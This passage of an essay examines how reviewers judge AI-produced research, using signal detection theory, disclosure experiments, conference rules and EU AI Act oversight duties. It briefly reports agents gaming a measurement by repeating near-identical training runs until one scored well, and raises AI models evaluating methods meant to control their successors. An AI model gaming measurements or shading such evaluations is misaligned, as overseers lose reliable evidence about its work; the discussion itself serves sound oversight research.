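Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the disclosure statement but consider withholding it from AI reviewers. A program can easily delete it before the AI reads the paper. Authors would still be responsible for their work, and the conference would still have a record to consult if someone reported invented data. Honest authors would no longer lose points for the statement, at least during review.

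The main objection is that the disclosure statement can tell a reviewer where to look for mistakes. If an agent ran the experiments, the code may need closer checking. But the AI reviewers in this experiment lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. A conference could give the statement to whoever verifies the results and withhold it from whoever rates the paper, which would preserve most of its value for accountability. Even if some discount for AI work is justified, nobody has shown that these AI reviewers apply an accurate one.

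An AI reviewer would still be biased if the disclosure statement were hidden. Other parts of a paper may mention AI, and a preference for AI prose would remain with no label effect to offset it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rough sum above would change from a 0.3-point penalty for AI authors who disclose to a 0.14-point advantage for all AI authors. That seems the lesser problem, since authors would no longer gain by concealing their AI use, but it would be unfair to people who write their own papers.

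Withholding the statement also protects authors only until publication. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), 727 people judged hypothetical cases of writing with AI, and those assigned to be readers thought disclosure more necessary than those assigned to be writers. Readers have a good claim to know how a paper was produced, and publishing the statement with the accepted paper would tell them. But colleagues and hiring committees would see it too, so authors worried about their reputations would still have a reason to understate what the AI did.

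## Designing fair evaluation and reliable oversight

Hiding a source label makes sense if the label only makes judges harsher, but not if it makes them check the work better. Researchers can separate these two effects with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise.

### Stricter judges and better judges

Suppose someone has to accept or reject each piece of work an AI produces. Reading a piece leaves them with an impression of its quality, a number x. For flawed work, x follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For sound work the standard deviation is also 1, but the mean is d′. The larger d′ is, the less the two kinds of work overlap and the better the judge's *discrimination*. The judge accepts whatever makes an impression above k, their *decision threshold*. If Φ(z) is the chance that a standard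 normal variable falls below z, then:

Share of sound work accepted = Φ(d′ − k)

Share of flawed work accepted = Φ(−k)

| d′ | Threshold | Sound work accepted | Flawed work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 89% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 60% | 11% |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 89% | 11% |

If the label "written by AI" only makes a judge with a d′ of 1.5 more suspicious, raising their threshold from 0.75 to 1.25, they let through half as much flawed work but turn away 17 more of every 100 sound pieces. If the label makes them more trusting, and the threshold falls to 0.25, they turn away less sound work but let through more flawed work. Both errors become rarer only if the label leads them to check more carefully, which raises d′, as in the last row. That takes real effort, because averaging independent readings raises d′ with the square root of their number, so getting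 from 1.5 to 2.5 would take about three readings.

Measuring accuracy alone misses most of this. If half the work is flawed, the judge is right 77 per cent of the time at the middle threshold and 75 per cent of the time at either of the others, even though the suspicious judge rejects 40 per cent of sound work and the trusting judge accepts 40 per cent of flawed work.

To separate the two effects, researchers work backwards from the acceptance rates. If Z is the inverse of Φ, S the share of sound work accepted and F the share of flawed work accepted, then:

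d′ = Z(S) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(S) + Z(F)]

Here c is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, so it is 0 for a neutral judge and positive for a strict one.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures in an experiment with 290 British adults, who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. A bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, so people needed less evidence before they said a theme was there. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who could explore the evidence with the AI's help, but got no recommendation, kept about the same threshold as those who worked alone. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw a bare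 recommendation.

The shift that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias may have been an improvement. They estimate that c was about 1.16 without AI, which is very strict, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. The evidence that d′ stayed the same is also weaker than the evidence that c moved. The formula for c includes a factor of ½, so c has half the standard error of d′ when both come from the same data. The standard error was 0.06 for c and therefore probably about 0.12 for d′, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of 0.2 in d′.

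They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about this kind of puzzle had better discrimination but no different threshold. This finding shows where knowledgeable people set their thresholds, but not whether an AI's recommendation moves those thresholds as far as it moves novices'. All the participants were also lay people.

AI judges can have unstable thresholds too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five LLMs check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half the recommendations broke exactly one requirement, and one of the customer reviews shown always revealed the problem. The experimenters varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its own work. The LLMs caught at least 99 per cent of the errors whatever the assistant claimed, but longer accounts of checking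 made them reject more of the good recommendations. In the most affected model, false rejections rose from 58 to 96 per cent, while two Claude models hardly changed.

Some of the false rejections occurred because, in some conditions, the LLMs were not told which restaurant a review was about and so could not confirm the assistant's claims. Adding the restaurant's name sharply reduced the false rejections. Chen and colleagues describe the remaining effect as a shift in threshold. But when a judge already catches nearly every error, a stricter threshold looks almost the same as a reduced ability to tell correct claims from errors, because both raise false rejections and catches have almost no room to rise. The errors were also easy to detect, and an LLM that catches every error when the evidence is in front of it might still miss one in a long proof.

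### When flawed work is rare

So far, half the work has been flawed. If only 5 per cent is, 1,000 pieces contain 50 flawed ones, and a judge with a d′ of 1.5 gets these results:

| Threshold | Sound pieces rejected (of 950) | Flawed pieces accepted (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 215 | 11 |
| 1.25 | 381 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 1.25 stops six more flawed pieces and costs 166 more sound ones. That is worth doing only if accepting a flawed piece is more than 27 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. When half the work was flawed, the same step was worth taking if accepting a flawed piece was one and a half times as bad. The general rule is:

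Best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(share flawed × cost of accepting flawed work) / (share sound × cost of rejecting sound work)]

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives people who check AI-assisted work an equivalent rule that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. It defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. By this standard, calling a judge gullible or paranoid requires knowing how common flawed work is and how much harm it does. If 5 per cent of work is flawed, and accepting flawed work is as harmful as rejecting sound work, the best threshold is −1.2. The judge then accepts nearly all the sound work and 89 per cent of the flawed work, so hardly needs to read any of it. If accepting flawed work is 19 times as harmful as rejecting sound work, the best threshold returns to 0.75.

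The harm done by rejecting sound work depends heavily on what happens next. Suspicion does a lot of harm if rejected papers are lost, but if they go to someone who runs the code, a false rejection takes only that person's time. At a threshold of 1.25, the judge would send on 426 of the 1,000 pieces, including 45 of the 50 flawed ones. If each closer check takes an hour, this threshold is better than the middle one whenever a flawed paper does more than 27 hours' worth of damage, which one in medicine or engineering could easily do.

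The rule also shows how far a source label can reasonably move a judge's threshold. If 20 per cent of AI papers and 5 per cent of human ones are flawed, and the costs are the same for both, a judge with a d′ of 1.5 should be stricter with AI papers by about 1.0, and one with a d′ of 2.5 by about 0.6. As in the Bayesian benchmark, a judge who is better at detecting flaws should rely less on the label. If the two kinds of paper are also flawed equally often, the label shouldn't move the threshold.

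### Remedies and their gaps

The 2 × 2 design of true and false labels isolates the label's effect on ratings. To learn whether a label makes judges stricter or more careful, an experimenter has to include both sound and flawed work under each label. Suppose judges accept 77 per cent of sound work and 23 per cent of flawed work under a human label. If they accept 60 and 11 per cent under an AI label, their ability to tell sound work from flawed (d′) is still 1.5, and the label has only made them stricter. If they accept 84 and 16 per cent, d′ has risen to 2 and the label has made them more careful.

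Such an experiment needs about 240 judgements of sound work and 240 of flawed work under each label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise in d′. Detecting a threshold shift of the same size takes only a quarter as many, so small experiments will tend to find that labels change only the threshold, even if discrimination changes too. Crossed labels also work only if readers believe them, and a real conference can't use false labels.

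Rewriting everything in a uniform style, as Si and colleagues did with research proposals, hides clues to authorship in the prose but not in the content. Clear writing is part of a good paper, so rewriting can also remove something judges ought to consider, and it can introduce errors. A person can compare two versions of a short proposal line by line, but doing the same for a forty-page proof would take a lot of work.

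An easier remedy is to have reviewers submit a score before they see the source label, then let them revise it and give a reason. The editor can compare the two scores and judge whether the reason justifies the difference. This doesn't help if the reviewer has already guessed the source. Some reviewers will also keep their first score to stay consistent, which would make the label's effect look smaller than it is. A reviewer who learns only afterwards that an agent wrote the code has also read the whole paper without knowing which parts to check most closely.

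Judging first can also help when the AI is a second judge instead of the author. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two arrangements. In one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. The accuracy with a tie-breaker is then:

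0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.826

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. The combined judgement is more accurate than either alone, and it needs the second person in only 38 per cent of cases. To do as well with advice, the first person would have to accept 70 per cent of the AI's right corrections and resist 70 per cent of its wrong ones. The dermatology physicians who used CORA fell slightly short of the equivalent standard. When they and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, the physicians' final answer was correct 64 per cent of the time, less often than when they worked alone. However, the assumption that judges err independently favours the tie-breaker, because a question that misleads one judge will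 often mislead the next.

Testing judges with planted errors is the only remedy here that measures d′ for a particular judge. The test has to include sound work, because a judge who rejects everything will catch every error. Chen and colleagues' worst model would have passed a test made up only of errors. A short test gives only a rough estimate of an individual's d′. If a reviewer catches all four planted errors, the catch rate is 100 per cent and d′ is infinite, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 4.5 out of 5. If the same reviewer wrongly flags one of six sound passages, their d′ is about 2.1, with a standard error of nearly 1. A journal would need many such tests before it could rank its reviewers.

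The threshold a judge uses in a test may also be wrong for real work. To save time, tests often contain as many flawed items as sound ones. By the rule above, a judge with a d′ of 1.5 who moves from such a test to work that is 5 per cent flawed should lower their threshold by almost 2. Discrimination is more likely to carry over, provided the planted errors resemble those that AI systems make. The judge may not be the cause of poor discrimination. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed interfaces and too little time among the things that stop people noticing faults, along with gaps in training and motivation.

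Measured outcomes, such as whether a result replicates or how much a training method improves a model, reduce the role of opinion. But they arrive late, and usually only for accepted work, unless the journal also follows up a random sample of the papers it rejects. Measurements can also be gamed, as when Epoch's agents repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well.

Review forms can have separate scores for correctness and importance. With a single overall score, a reviewer who finds no mistakes in an AI paper can still mark it down without explaining why. Separate scores let an editor see whether AI papers at a conference are marked down for errors or for seeming unimportant. Reviewers may still let one score influence the other, and the importance score may be unfair.

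### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics separates correctness from importance more cleanly than any other science. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the ones before. In the model, d′ becomes so large that sound and flawed proofs no longer overlap, so under the Bayesian benchmark there should be no discount for an AI author. People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions to make sure the program has checked the intended theorem, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

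This has not ended the argument over AI in mathematics. In September 2026 Terence Tao posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The signatories accept that LLMs can solve major open problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. They also warn that companies now rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, and that mass-producing true or false statements could damage the field.

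Experts can have a lower opinion of AI work without doubting that it is right. Much of this is a reasonable inference, like the one a hiring committee makes about an AI-assisted paper. If a proof no longer shows that anyone understands the subject better, it is weaker evidence of progress, although the theorem is just as true. But the inference is about averages. A particular AI proof may contain a new idea that mathematicians can learn from, and assuming otherwise without reading it would be clear authorship bias. The complaint about credit is a separate issue. A company can fail to cite its predecessors regardless of how good its proof is, and the remedy is better citation rather than a lower opinion of the mathematics.

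The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not every leading mathematician agreed with it. Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign and explained the decision in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published by the site Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed with their tools. Nguyen's best example is the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof thousands of pages long that no one person can fully absorb. If mathematicians accept that as an achievement, they can't reject an AI's proof merely because it takes a whole community to interpret it. The example doesn't answer the point about speed, however, because the classification took decades and people came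 to understand the parts as they wrote them.

If proofs no longer measure understanding, mathematicians need something else that does. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as the profession has given it for proofs. An AI can write explanations too, so this would not settle who deserves the credit. But a researcher can test explanations without asking anyone's opinion of the author, which helps make evaluation fair. Each student could read one of two explanations, without knowing who wrote it, and then try to solve an unfamiliar problem.

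STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, has chosen to test the authors instead. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies the rules for the 2027 meeting on the grounds that people can use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Conferences are partly for hearing talks, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions is no use to the audience. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, every listed author must be human, nobody may appear on more than five submissions, and authors must disclose substantive AI use. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, partly so that people stand behind their work and partly because the other rules would be hard to apply to anonymous authors.

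Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas and difficulties. An AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. The video is a sensible way to judge the author's understanding separately from the paper's correctness, since bluffing through half an hour of explanation is much harder than submitting a polished manuscript.

The way reviewers use the video is less fair. According to the policy document, reviewers still evaluate the paper, but the video may help when they suspect that an AI wrote a paper its authors don't understand. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the video, but let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. If reviewers mostly watch the videos of authors they suspect, only those authors risk rejection for a poor talk. Suppose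 one talk in ten is poor, whether a human or an AI wrote the paper. Suspected authors then lose a tenth of their papers this way and the others lose none, even if the suspicions are no better than guesses. Requiring one reviewer of each paper to watch part of its video would fix this, though it would take reviewers more time.

Naming authors also brings back the older problem of bias toward famous researchers. Evidence from ICLR suggests that they score lower when reviewers can't see who they are, so they will probably score higher at STOC. Reviewers may also treat a known name as proof that somebody understands the paper, and look for AI in the work of newcomers. The video could help newcomers show what they know, but only if somebody watches it. The rules have not kept the number of submissions down either. STOC expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules,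 and its public list has 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used in areas such as hiring and education, and those in regulated products such as medical devices. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which is known as automation bias.

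None of this applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to take effect by August 2027 at the latest. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I. It will cover systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

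The duty concerns awareness, which is a weak remedy. Even a course on evaluating LLMs' output did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan against planted errors. A warning may also just make people stricter. In the model, an overseer who moves from 0.75 to 1.25 after reading about automation bias accepts fewer of the AI's mistakes but also rejects more of its good advice, and rejecting good advice in a hospital can hurt patients too. Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, though its requirement that overseers understand what a system can do might also cover under-reliance.

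In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce, because it falls on the provider, while the person who over-relies on the system works for the deployer. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias. The standards could also require a test that mixes planted errors with sound outputs and reports how often overseers miss the errors and how often they reject the sound outputs. An inspector could check these rates far more easily than whether overseers are aware of the bias.

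For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, Article 14 goes beyond raising awareness and forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. If each person accepts 77 per cent of correct matches and 23 per cent of false ones, and they judge independently, both accept 60 per cent of the correct matches and only 5 per cent of the false ones. A single person strict enough to accept 60 per cent of the correct matches would still accept 11 per cent of the false ones. The advantage of using two people disappears if the second simply confirms what the first decided.

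The EU AI Act will mostly not affect scientists who judge AI-made research. Article 2 exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, along with their output, and the recitals justify this by the freedom of science. General-purpose LLMs don't qualify for this exemption, but reviewing papers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Journals and AI companies will have to decide for themselves how people should oversee AI-made science.

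### AI-produced safety research

That decision matters most for AI safety research, which examines whether AI systems behave as their developers intend and how to make sure they do. If AI agents do some of this research, its reviewers need a policy on source labels.

The best argument for disclosing AI authorship is that one model's mistakes are not independent across papers. If 20 groups of people each report that a safety method works, a reader has something like 20 pieces of evidence. If one model wrote all 20 papers, the same flaw could affect all of them, and a reader who didn't know they shared a source would be far too confident in the result. Editors also need to know which model wrote a paper so they don't choose it as a reviewer. A model can also have something like a conflict of interest when it evaluates itself or a method for controlling its successors. Journals ask human authors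 to declare such interests even though most of them are honest.

The risk of harm justifies extra suspicion of AI-written safety papers only when they report good news. Accepting a false assurance that a system is safe could do enormous harm, but rejecting a sound warning of danger could do as much. In the model, a reviewer whose threshold rises from 0.75 to 1.25 on seeing an AI label rejects 40 per cent of the sound warnings instead of 23 per cent. A cautious reviewer should therefore be stricter with AI papers that report a system is safe and more lenient with those that report a problem. A general distrust of AI authors makes the reviewer stricter with both.

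The case against telling reviewers about AI use is that they may have no time to do anything with the label except mark the paper down, and authors who expect that will describe the AI's role as vaguely as they can. If nearly every safety paper soon involves AI, as already seems to be the case for papers at ICLR, the label also won't help anyone find the weak ones.

These arguments concern different people, so a journal doesn't need one disclosure rule for everyone. The editor should know which model did what, because only the editor can notice that several papers share a source. Whoever checks the experiments should know too, and should get the agent's code and full records, which are far more useful than an AI-authorship label. Reviewers who judge whether the question matters can score the paper before learning its source.

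It is less clear what to do when one overworked reviewer has to fill all these roles, as often happens. A journal could help decide by running an experiment in which volunteers review AI-written safety papers, some with planted errors. It would tell a random half of the volunteers that AI wrote the papers. If those who know the source are better at telling flawed papers from sound ones (a higher d′), reviewers should see the label from the start. If they are only stricter, reviewers should see it after scoring. Some planted errors would have to be subtle, such as a test that a model could pass without being safe, because almost any reviewer will catch a wrong number in a table, with or without a label.
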